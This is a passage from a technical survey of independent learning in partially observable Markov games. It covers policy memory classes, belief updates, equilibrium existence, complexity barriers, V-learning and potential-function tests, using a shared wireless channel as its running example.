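A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, so it can't compare that observation with earlier ones. A finite-window policy uses only the last $m$ observations and the $m-1$ actions between them.

A finite-state controller has $k$ memory modes. One rule picks the action based on the current mode and observation, and a second picks the next mode based on those and the action. With two modes, a controller can remember one bit from the first step indefinitely, which no window can do. A full-history policy can use everything the agent has seen and done, including the number of steps so far.

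| Class | Probabilities to choose, with binary observations and actions | An equilibrium within the class rules out gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 2 | Other memoryless policies |
| Window of $m$ observations | $2^{2m-1}$ once the window is full (8 for $m=2$, 32 for $m=3$) | Other policies on the same window |
| Controller with $k$ modes | $4k^2-2k$ (12 for $k=2$, 56 for $k=4$) | Other controllers with $k$ modes |
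| Full history over $T$ steps | $2(4^T-1)/3$ (2,730 for $T=6$) | Any policy that uses local information |

The first three counts are for policies that do not depend on the step number. If the policy may change with the step number, as in Jordan and Kamgarpour's definition, each step needs its own set of probabilities. A designer can also fix a controller's second rule in advance, as Yang and Doan (2026) do in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, which leaves only $2k$ probabilities to learn.

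The last column follows a definition from *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024), where a joint policy is an equilibrium "with respect to" a class if no agent gains by switching to another policy in that class. An agent with more memory than the class allows may still have a better reply. If the other agents use controllers, that reply depends on a belief about their memory modes as well as the joint state, and finite memory may not be enough to implement it.

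This problem does not arise in a fully observed Markov game, because extra memory does not help an agent against policies that depend only on the current state. For agents that remember only a window of recent observations, Jordan and Kamgarpour bound how much one agent can gain by switching to a policy that uses its full history. The bound shrinks as the window grows, provided that the distant past's influence on beliefs fades quickly enough.

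### What a second reading is worth

Take agent 1 in the channel example, in the version where collisions destroy packets. As in the earlier calculation, a reading of "full" and a wait take its belief that its buffer is full from 0.5 to 0.94. Now the sensor reads "empty". By Bayes' rule the new belief is

$$\frac{0.94\times0.1}{0.94\times0.1+0.06\times0.9}=\frac{0.094}{0.148}\approx0.635.$$

The buffer is still probably full. An agent that started from 0.5 and saw only the "empty" reading would put the chance at 0.1.

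The agent needs to look back only as far as its last transmission, because transmitting resets the belief to 0.4. If the agent never waits more than $m-1$ times in a row, a window of $m$ observations gives it the exact belief. An agent that waits for long stretches needs a longer window, so the right length depends on the policy as well as the sensor.

A more accurate belief helps an agent only if it changes what the agent does. In the channel example, trying to send from an empty buffer carries no penalty, so the agent may as well try. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's two-user channel, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.15 and sending a queued packet earns a reward of 0.3. An attempt there can have a positive expected reward only if the probability that a packet is queued is above one half, so the belief matters.

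### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give a tiny example of what memory can add. One agent has two actions, A and B, and the two states produce the same observation. In the first state, A earns 1 and leads to the second state, while B earns −1 and changes nothing. In the second state the roles are swapped. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

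- Always playing the same action earns at best a single 1 and then −1 for ever, for a total of −8.
- Flipping a fair coin at every step earns 0 on average.
- Alternating between A and B earns at worst a single −1 and then 1 for ever, for a total of 8.

An agent that saw the state would earn 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has to repeat the same action, which loses reward in this game. Choosing actions by coin flip avoids half of that loss, and one bit of memory avoids nearly all of it. Multiplying the rewards by a constant can make the gaps between these policies arbitrarily large.

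The missing bit also affects learning. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) tests an idealized learning rule with no sampling noise on a version of this task. When the observations carried no information, a learner that explored a lot took about 580 updates to reach the coin flip. A learner that mostly exploited kept switching between almost always choosing one action and almost always choosing the other, and earned about −1 per step. When this learner could condition on its own last action, it learned to alternate in at most two updates.

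An agent can use a clock instead of the bit. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) studies policies that repeat with a fixed period and notes that a longer period is not always better. In the two-state example, a period of two earns 1 per step, but the best deterministic pattern of period three earns only ⅓ per step because it must play some action twice in a row.

The same trick helps in the channel example, again with lost packets and long-run average rewards. Suppose first that all three agents transmit at every step. Each neighbour then sends a packet with probability 0.4, independently of the past, so the expected value of sending a packet is always 0.52 for the end agents and 0.04 for agent 2. Each agent receives 0.4 new packets per step on average, so it cannot send more than that in the long run. Always transmitting is therefore a best reply, even for an agent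 with unlimited memory. The end agents each earn about 0.21 per step, and agent 2 earns about 0.02.

If each agent has one bit of memory and all start at the same time, agents 1 and 3 can transmit on odd steps and agent 2 on even steps. Each buffer then has two chances to fill between transmissions, so it is full with probability 0.64 at its agent's turn, and each agent earns 0.32 per step. This is an equilibrium even if a deviating agent can remember its full history. If agent 1 sends a packet out of turn, the packet is worth 0.23 on average. Holding the packet until its turn is worth 0.6 to the agent, which is the reward of 1 minus the 0.4 chance of a fresh packet that it gives up. Agent 2 would lose 0.54 on each packet sent out of turn.

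Adding one bit of memory raises the group's total from 0.43 to 0.96, and the agents don't use their sensors in either equilibrium. Independent learners still have to find the schedule, and the game doesn't specify which of them should take the odd steps.

### Beliefs about what the neighbours saw

When collided packets are lost, agent 1's readings carry no information about its neighbours, so it needs to know only how often they interfere at each step. If collided packets stay in the buffer, the readings do carry such information, and agent 1 needs to know more than this frequency.

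Suppose agents 2 and 3 transmit whenever their sensors read "full". Agent 1 reads "full" at the first step, so its belief is 0.9, and it transmits. If its packet met one from agent 2, its buffer is certainly still full. Otherwise its buffer is full with probability 0.4. Agent 2 put a packet on the air if its buffer was full and its sensor read correctly, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Agent 1's belief about its own buffer is therefore

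$$0.9\,(0.45\times1+0.55\times0.4)+0.1\times0.4=0.643.$$

The belief would be 0.4 if agent 2 had been certain to wait, and 0.67 if it had been certain to transmit. Agent 1 therefore can't work out the state of its own buffer without assumptions about what agent 2 saw and did.

The two buffers are now linked as well, since a collision leaves both full. Agent 1's sensor measures only agent 1's buffer, but its readings now also give evidence about agent 2's. Before its next reading, agent 1 puts the chance that agent 2's buffer is full at 0.69. That chance rises to 0.78 if the sensor reads "full" and falls to 0.53 if it reads "empty".

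Suppose agent 2 also acts on a belief. Its belief depends on what it thinks agents 1 and 3 did, and therefore on what it thinks their sensors read. Agent 1 has to estimate that belief to predict agent 2's next move, and agent 2 has to do the same for agent 1. *State Uncertainty* describes this regress of agents reasoning about each other's reasoning and gives it as the reason the usual belief update fails in these games.

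The regress stops if agent 1 knows the others' policies, because it can then treat their memories as part of the hidden state. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) defines an agent's private belief as a distribution over the state and the other agents' private information. With memoryless neighbours, agent 1's belief covers 8 joint buffer states. If each neighbour has a two-mode controller, it covers 32 combinations. If both neighbours use their full histories, it covers 8 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 combinations by the third step. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) takes the view of a trusted planner, who tracks a joint distribution over the hidden state and every agent's history. An independent learner can't compute any of these beliefs, because it doesn't know the others'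 policies.

Choosing what to remember would be much easier if actions were public. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), all players see all past actions and react only to the last few, so those few joint actions serve as a state that everyone knows. For games with private signals on both sides, *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) proves that finite memory is enough for a player who wants some chance of reaching a target, but that the amount needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

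### Aliasing and non-stationarity

Agents in these games face two obstacles that are easy to confuse. Aliasing means that different situations produce the same signal, or the same window of signals. Non-stationarity means that the agent's problem changes because the other agents are learning. Barfuss and Mann's formula for what an observation implies contains both:

$$B_i(s\mid o)=\frac{O_i(o\mid s)\,P^\pi(s)}{\sum_{s'}O_i(o\mid s')\,P^\pi(s')}.$$

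Here $P^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the game spends in state $s$ under the joint policy $\pi$. Aliasing occurs when $B_i$ is spread over several states that require different actions. It remains even when the other agents keep their policies fixed, as shown by the two-state example, which has only one agent. Non-stationarity comes from $P^\pi$, which changes whenever any agent changes its policy.

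More memory helps with aliasing but doesn't remove non-stationarity. With retransmission, suppose that agent 1 read "full", transmitted and then read "empty". Its buffer is full with probability 0.10 if agent 2 transmits 20% of the time, but 0.35 if agent 2 has since learned to transmit 80% of the time. Agent 1's memory is the same in both cases. A longer window may even make learning harder, because each window occurs less often and the data on it are older. Slower learning by the neighbours would reduce the non-stationarity, but it wouldn't help the agent with two look-alike states.

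Aliasing can also mean that no memoryless policy is best for every observation. When the state is visible, one policy maximizes the value of every state at once. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two different observations lead to two states that look alike. One action earns 100 in the state reached from the first observation and loses 100 in the state reached from the second, and the other action does the reverse. A memoryless agent can therefore raise the value of one observation only by lowering the value of the other. They conclude that long-run average reward is the better objective when part of the state is hidden, because it gives one number per policy.

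### Whether an equilibrium exists

An equilibrium always exists when agents remember their full histories and the game has a fixed number of steps. *State Uncertainty* shows this by listing every plan each agent could follow and treating the choice of a plan as a single move in one large game. That game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in which agents pick plans at random. An agent that remembers everything can get the same effect by randomizing at each step instead, which gives a product policy.

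Discounted games that never end have approximate equilibria for the same reason, since cutting them off after enough steps changes the total reward very little. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, everything after step 66 is worth at most 0.01 by Cunha and colleagues' formula. Specifying a full-history policy for those 66 steps takes about $10^{39}$ probabilities, even with binary signals and actions. The guarantee does not extend to long-run average rewards, and Bose and colleagues note that games with private signals may then lack even approximate equilibria.

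Limiting memory can remove an equilibrium. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper jumps there, and if the goalkeeper favours one side, she shoots at the other. In any equilibrium, both would therefore have to choose each side with equal probability. But then her two choices differ half the time, and she can raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1 by always choosing left, so the game has no equilibrium. It would have one if she could flip a single coin at the start and follow it both times, but she would need to remember the result.

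The standard proof that an equilibrium exists fails for memoryless agents when an agent's actions at different times must be coordinated. The proof works only if the average of two policies is also in the policy class. Averaging two memoryless policies means picking one at random and keeping to it, and the agent has to remember which one it picked, so the average is not memoryless.

The problem does not arise when all agents share one reward and either the horizon is finite or rewards are discounted. Some joint policy in the class then has the highest value, and no agent can improve on it by changing only its own policy. Sang and Maheshwari instead change the game by replacing full histories with finite windows, which makes it an ordinary finite Markov game with a guaranteed equilibrium. An equilibrium of the changed game is only an approximate equilibrium of the original, and only under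 conditions on how fast the past stops mattering.

Deciding whether a particular game has an equilibrium within given memory bounds is hard in general. Bose and colleagues give a method that does this for any fixed number of players. It uses a reasonable amount of computer memory but may take exponential time. Even with a single agent, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits to Littman.

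Limiting memory can also create equilibria. Suppose two radio nodes share a channel for ten steps, and each chooses low or high power at every step. At each step, they earn 3 each if both use low power and 1 each if both use high power. If only one uses high power, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each node's signal is the other's previous choice, and the first signal is "low". If both nodes copy their latest signal, they use low power throughout and earn 30 each.

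A node that uses high power gains 1 immediately and loses 3 at the next step, when the other node copies it. Step ten is the last step, so no loss follows it, and a node does best against a copier by using high power only then. A memoryless node without a clock can't do that. Against a copier, the signal it sees is "low" at steps one and two, and after that it is the node's own action from two steps earlier. The node is therefore as likely to use high power at step nine, where it loses 2 overall, as at step ten, where it gains 1. The loss outweighs the gain, so copying is an equilibrium among memoryless policies.

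If the nodes can count to ten, using low power at every step is no longer an equilibrium. A node can switch to high power at the last step and earn 31 instead of 30. The other node can foresee this, so it has no reason to use low power at step nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. With full histories, both nodes therefore use high power at every step in every equilibrium, and each earns 10. The predicted reward thus depends on whether the real devices can keep a count.

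## What rules out a general guarantee

Even when a game has an equilibrium, independent learners may have no practical way to reach it. Sometimes the equilibrium is too hard to compute, even for a program that knows the whole game. Sometimes the agents' signals carry too little information about the state, or the agents fail because each learns on its own. The remedy depends on the cause, so a better sensor won't help if the game's equilibria are hard to compute.

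All the negative results in this section are worst-case results. Each shows that no method works for every game in a certain class, but a particular game in that class may still be easy.

### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in a one-shot game with two players and no hidden information. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a second end of a path in an enormous graph, given one end. A solution always exists, but the path to it may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class, and most experts believe none exists.

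If independent learners with simple update rules always got close to a Nash equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, one computer could simulate them all and solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently. This argument rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but not convergence in the very long run.

The problem remains PPAD-hard even when the reward graph is sparse. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) note in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that earlier work had already proved this for graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours.

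Coarse correlated equilibria are much easier to find in one-shot games. A linear program finds one exactly, and agents who each keep their regret low reach an approximate one. In games with states, the difficulty depends on the kind of policy. The CCE defined earlier picks a joint policy once, before play starts, whereas a stationary Markov CCE draws a new joint action at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

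Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard for two players with a discount factor of ½. Their games are turn-based, so at each state one player's action alone determines the rewards and the next state. Making the players' choices independent therefore changes nobody's value and turns a CCE into a Nash equilibrium, so finding a CCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. To show that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in these games, they build circuits out of states. The probability of playing action 1 at a state represents the value on a wire, and the rewards make it unprofitable to play anything except what the gate requires.

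*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows that finding a stationary Markov CCE can be PPAD-complete even in games where CCEs and Nash equilibria differ. In the two-player games it studies, both players affect the rewards, but one player, the controller, determines every transition. The problem is PPAD-complete even with two actions per player. This rules out the possibility, open until then, that CCEs were hard to compute only because they coincided with Nash equilibria.

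The NOT gate shows how the construction works. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the second player plays 1. The discount factor is 1/16, and values are weighted averages of rewards, so they lie between 0 and 1. At the gate's output state, the controller can play 0 and move to the input state, or play 1 and move to a dead end worth ½.

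- If the second player plays 1 at the input state at most a quarter of the time, that state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller. The controller therefore prefers the dead end and plays 1 at the output.
- If the second player plays 1 there at least three quarters of the time, the input state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller plays 0 at the output.

In both cases the second player copies the controller at the output state, so the output is the opposite of the input. The argument depends only on how often each player chooses each action, so it also holds when the players' actions are correlated.

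Both hardness proofs apply at a fixed level of accuracy if the equilibrium must hold from every starting state. If it only has to hold on average over starting states, the proofs work only if the required accuracy becomes finer as the game grows or an unproved conjecture about PPAD is true.

The obstacle disappears if policies may depend on the time step. With a fixed horizon, one can start at the last step, where the game is one-shot, find a CCE for each state and use its values as payoffs one step earlier. The same approach works for discounted games, because one can cut them off after enough steps. It doesn't work for stationary policies, because the value of a state depends on what the same policy earns at later steps. Farina and colleagues point out that in single-controller games, no-regret learning also finds a CCE efficiently if the players may draw a shared random seed at the start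 and use it throughout.

### Signals that carry too little information

Private information makes planning hard even for agents who share one reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study the problem of deciding whether the agents in a Dec-POMDP have a joint policy that earns at least a given total reward over a horizon shorter than the number of states. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which roughly means that just writing down and checking a proposed plan can take exponential time. NEXP is known to be larger than P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, so the general problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

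The next table compares this with simpler planning problems. The results for agents with independent states come from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). The last column places variants of the channel example in these classes, assuming that every agent earns the total reward. The classes describe how the work grows with the size of the game, so they don't imply that three buffers are hard to handle.

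| Who acts, and on what | Complexity of planning | Variant of the channel example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | One controller sees all three buffers |
| Several agents that each see their own independent state | NP-complete | Collisions destroy packets, and sensors are perfect |
| One agent with noisy signals | PSPACE-complete | One controller reads all three sensors |
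| Several agents with noisy signals of their own independent states | At most NEXP; left open whether it is lower | Collisions destroy packets, and sensors are noisy |
| Several agents with private signals and no further restriction | NEXP-complete | Collided packets stay in the buffer |

The NEXP proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid can be covered with given types of tile so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the game, two squares are chosen at random, and each agent learns the position of one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the team can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both agents answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. With 1,024 squares on each side,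 the game lasts about 40 steps, but each agent's plan has to cover more than a million squares.

This result concerns the best joint policy, which is a more demanding target than an equilibrium. But an agent whose neighbours follow fixed memoryless policies still faces a POMDP, so finding its best reply, and therefore computing the Nash gap, is PSPACE-hard in general. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman note that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon case.

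All of this assumes that the planner knows the game. Learners who don't may also need an impossible amount of data. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, a combination lock with a hidden state. One action is correct at each step, and a single mistake forfeits the reward for that episode. The observations don't show whether the agent has made a mistake until the last step. The agent can only try one sequence after another, and with two actions and 20 steps there are 524,288 of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no data it could use to work out the combination.

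They also rule out such locks by requiring the POMDP to be weakly revealing, which means that different mixtures of states always produce different distributions of observations. The smallest singular value $\alpha$ of the observation matrix measures how much these distributions differ. When $\alpha>0$, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with $1/\alpha$, although the known algorithms still need exponential computing time.

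The agents' joint observations can be weakly revealing even when no single agent's observations are. In the channel example, which has eight joint buffer states, pooling the three sensor readings gives an eight-by-eight observation matrix whose smallest singular value is $0.8^3\approx0.51$, so the joint readings are weakly revealing. A single agent's reading has only two possible values, so it can't distinguish all mixtures of the eight states. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove that weakly revealing joint observations are enough to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium from polynomially many episodes when there are few agents. But their algorithm controls every agent and pools all the observations, so the agents don't learn independently.

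They also prove what can go wrong when a learner sees only its own observations and actions. In some two-player zero-sum games its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in the size of the game. This happens although:

- the joint observations are fully revealing, with $\alpha=1$,
- the opponent plays one fixed policy that the learner knows,
- the learner knows everything about the game except the observation probabilities.

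If the players see each other's observations and actions after every episode, as in a replay of a video game, total regret grows only like the square root of the number of episodes. Regret here is the gap between the learner's reward and what it could secure against the worst possible opponent. The difficulty therefore can't come from an opponent who keeps changing. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that all the agents run together, because the opponent in the theorem does nothing to help the learner.

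### Learners who don't know each other's payoffs

Some games are tiny and fully visible, and natural learning rules still fail in them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies but only on its own payoff function:

$$\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i).$$

These players can see one another's strategies, so they know more than an independent learner does. Even so, no smooth, deterministic rule of this form converges stably to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

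One of their proofs uses three players in a ring. Each picks one of two actions and earns 1 if its action differs from the next player's. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. Suppose a smooth uncoupled rule converges in this game and in every game with slightly different payoffs.

Pick a number $y$ close to ½. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the unique equilibrium to $(y,½,½)$, where the numbers are the players' probabilities of their first action. The rule must stand still at that point in the changed game, so player 1 doesn't adjust there. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it doesn't adjust at that point in the original game either. This holds for every $y$ near ½, which means that player 1's adjustment doesn't react to its own strategy:

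$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_1}=0\quad\text{at the equilibrium.}$$

The same argument applies to the other two players. The matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$ therefore has zeros along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. For the equilibrium to be stable, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, which is impossible.

The game has only eight outcomes, and each reward depends on only one neighbour, so more computing power or a sparser graph would not help. Restricting the payoffs would help. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player can infer the other's payoffs from their own. A weaker target would also help, since uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, a subset of CCEs. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously call this a "Coordination Conservation Law", because the coordination must be in either the learning rule or the equilibrium.

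Randomness and a little memory change the result. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who repeat a one-shot game and see everyone's past actions. Each player follows a simple rule:

- If all the players did the same in the last two rounds, and my action was a best reply, I repeat it.
- Otherwise I pick an action at random.

If the game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, play eventually settles on one with probability 1. A memory of two rounds is enough for this, though one round isn't in general. In games whose equilibria require randomizing, a longer memory makes the long-run frequencies of the players' actions approach an approximate equilibrium.

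The rule searches blindly, and the number of rounds it needs grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the three agents in the channel example have full buffers in every round. The one-shot game then has two equilibria in which no agent randomizes: either the two end agents send, or only the middle one does. The rule reaches one of them after about 34 rounds on average. With ten agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium, it takes about a million rounds, because the agents must hit the equilibrium by chance twice in a row. With twenty agents, it takes about a trillion. Independent learners can't use the rule as it stands, because they don't see the other agents' actions.

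### Regret when deviations can use the past

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that vanishing regret is much harder to achieve in finite-horizon Markov games than in one-shot games, even when every player sees the state. The paper measures regret against the best fixed policy, which may use the history of the episode.

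| Setting | What no algorithm can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, known game, policies that depend on the current state and step | Give every player vanishing regret in polynomial time | PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Three players, known game, any independent policies | The same | They have no polynomial-time algorithm that uses randomness either |
| $m$ players, unknown game, any independent policies | Give every player vanishing regret without a number of episodes exponential in $m$ | None |

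The results hold even for a central program that controls all the players, as long as the players randomize independently in each episode. The results therefore cover every independent learner in these games.

The proof starts from the fact that if every player has low regret over $T$ episodes, a random pick among the $T$ joint policies is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game that repeats a one-shot game many times within an episode. A player who watches the early steps can work out roughly which of the $T$ policies the others are using and reply to it, provided $T$ is small enough for the history to identify the policy. The random pick can then be an approximate CCE only if the $T$ policies include something close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

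Extra memory doesn't help against a single policy that depends only on the current state, but it does help against a policy drawn at random from several such policies, because past actions indicate which one was drawn. Foster and colleagues note that efficient independent learning is possible under a weaker guarantee, where regret counts only deviations that ignore the past.

### What V-learning achieves

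V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *V-Learning*, finds a CCE in any finite-horizon Markov game with finitely many states and actions. Each agent sees the full state, its own actions and its own rewards, and it needs no information about the others' actions. For every state and step it keeps one value estimate and one bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among actions that has low regret even when their payoffs change arbitrarily. At step $h$ of an episode, in state $s$, the agent:

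1. draws an action from its current policy and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$,
2. updates its value estimate,
$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$
3. reports the result to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts the policy for that state and step.

Here $t$ counts the visits to $s$ at step $h$, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The agent also caps each estimate at the most reward it could still earn in the episode. Because the agent estimates values only for states, it never has to estimate the value of each joint action. Ten agents with ten actions each would have ten billion joint actions per state.

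V-learning needs on the order of $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms, to reach an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any one agent has. The formula has no separate term for the number of agents, but on a network $S$ usually grows with it. Twenty agents, each with one buffer that is either empty or full, have about a million joint states.

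After training, the agents play the CCE by sampling from the policies they used during training. Each agent first picks a random past episode. At every step, it then looks up earlier visits to the current state, picks one at random with a preference for recent visits, and plays the policy it used on that visit. All the agents must make the same random picks, so they need to share a random seed before they start, and they must also store their past policies. This extra step is necessary because, as Foster and colleagues showed, the training policies can't themselves guarantee every agent vanishing regret unless PPAD-complete problems are easy.

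Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang offer an alternative called SPoCMAR, which has a larger bound on the number of training episodes but whose output depends only on the current state and the step number. Its agents need shared randomness during training as well. For a game the size of the channel example, with eight joint states, two actions, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, the main terms of the two bounds are about 160 million episodes for V-learning and $10^{16}$ for SPoCMAR. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real run may need far fewer episodes.

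Other versions of V-learning also assume that agents can see the state. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a version that updates in stages and requires no communication during training. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts this approach to games in which the other agents affect each agent only through an aggregate of their actions, and agents need not know that the others exist. None of these guarantees covers the channel example as defined, because its agents see only noisy readings of their own buffers.

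### Reading a convergence claim

Any claim that independent learners converge in an arbitrary partially observable Markov game must rest on an unstated assumption, allow exponential time or data, or concern a solution weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The assumption may be in the definition of an observation, since many "decentralized" methods give every agent the full state. The exponential term is often in a bound's constant rather than its rate, and a bound that falls like $T^{-1/2}$ is of little use if its constant grows exponentially with the number of agents or the length of the memory. The weaker solution may be a CCE that needs a shared seed, or an equilibrium that considers only memoryless deviations.

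An explicit assumption is usually the easiest of these to work with, because one can often check it before training starts. Etesami's last-iterate result, for example, requires variational stability. Other theorems require testable properties of the game, such as a potential function, local states that evolve independently, or sufficiently weak influence between agents.

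## Testing for a potential function

In some games, a single function captures every agent's incentives. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that satisfies

$$\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)=V_i(\pi')-V_i(\pi)$$

for every agent $i$, every starting state and all joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value. If all agents share a reward, their common value is such a function, but agents with different rewards can have one too. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomizes.

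The definition covers infinitely many policies, so nobody can check it case by case. A practical test checks both the rewards in a single round and how agents affect one another's later states and actions.

### Testing the rewards

Suppose agent $i$ switches from action $a_i$ to $a_i'$, then agent $j$ switches from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, then $i$ switches back, and then $j$ does. Nobody else moves. A potential would end where it started, so the four gains, each counted for the agent that moves, must add up to zero. This condition is the same as

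$$\Delta_{ij}r_i=\Delta_{ij}r_j,\qquad \Delta_{ij}r=r(a_i',a_j')-r(a_i',a_j)-r(a_i,a_j')+r(a_i,a_j).$$

The second mixed difference $\Delta_{ij}r_i$ is the change in agent $i$'s gain from switching actions when agent $j$ also switches. Monderer and Shapley showed in 1996 that a one-shot game has a potential exactly when $\Delta_{ij}r_i = \Delta_{ij}r_j$ for every pair of agents, every pair of switches and every fixed choice by the others. Matching pennies has no potential, because the two differences are 4 and −4.

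In the channel example, rewards depend only on who puts a packet on the air, so it is enough to switch each $x_i$ between 0 and 1. For two neighbours, both differences are −1.2 whatever the third agent does. For agents 1 and 3, both are zero. The test passes. To find the potential, start from silence, let the agents send one at a time and add up their gains:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_i x_i-1.2\sum_{i\sim j}x_ix_j,$$

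where the second sum counts each link once. This is not the total reward, which counts each collision twice. If all three agents send, $\phi$ is 0.6 but the total reward is −1.8.

Now suppose that collisions are all-or-nothing, so that a sender earns 1 if no neighbour sends and 0 otherwise:

$$r_i=x_i\prod_{j\sim i}(1-x_j).$$

For agents 1 and 2, the differences are −1 and $-(1-x_3)$, respectively. They agree when agent 3 is silent. When agent 3 sends, agent 2's packet is lost whatever agent 1 does, but agent 2 can still block agent 1's packet. The test therefore fails on the line of three. If all three agents interfered with each other, both differences would be $-(1-x_3)$ and the test would pass. The potential would then be 1 if anyone sends and 0 otherwise.

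A more realistic radio model behaves the same way. In an example from Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, each user chooses a transmission power $a_i$ and earns a data rate of

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{h_ia_i}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}h_ja_j}\Big),$$

plus a bonus for remaining battery. Here $h_i$ is the strength of user $i$'s channel. The rate equals $\log(1+\sum_jh_ja_j)$ minus a term that user $i$ can't affect, so the first logarithm serves as a potential for the data rates. This works because every user interferes with every other. If only neighbours on the line of three interfere, the same formula fails the test.

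Rescaling the rewards sometimes fixes a failed test. If a collision lowers agent 1's reward by 1.2 and agent 2's by 0.8, multiplying agent 2's rewards by 1.5 makes the differences agree. When each collision gives each sender a fixed penalty, such weights always exist if the agents form a line, but may not if they form a loop. Leonardos and colleagues note that their convergence results also hold for weighted potentials.

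Learners may also converge in a game that fails the test. With all-or-nothing collisions and buffers that are always full, sending never lowers an agent's reward. Gradient learners therefore never reduce their sending probabilities, and since these can't exceed 1, they must converge. If all three agents start at ½ and learn in continuous time, they converge to a Nash equilibrium in which agents 1 and 3 always send and agent 2 sends about 59% of the time.

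### When agents affect each other's future

If the rewards pass, each one splits into $r_i=\phi+u_i$, where $u_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. In a single round, agent $i$ can ignore $u_i$. Over many rounds, its value is

$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tu_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every agent and would make a good $\Phi$. But the second term also depends on agent $i$'s policy if its actions change what the others later do or which states they reach.

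When collisions destroy packets and agents see only their own sensors, agent 1 has no such influence. Its second term involves only $x_2$ and $x_3$, which evolve the same way whatever agent 1 does. The channel example therefore has an exact Markov potential. Jordan and Kamgarpour use the same argument and require $\phi$ to match changes in an agent's own state as well as its action. The example meets this condition because the reward depends on agent $i$'s state and action only through $x_i$.

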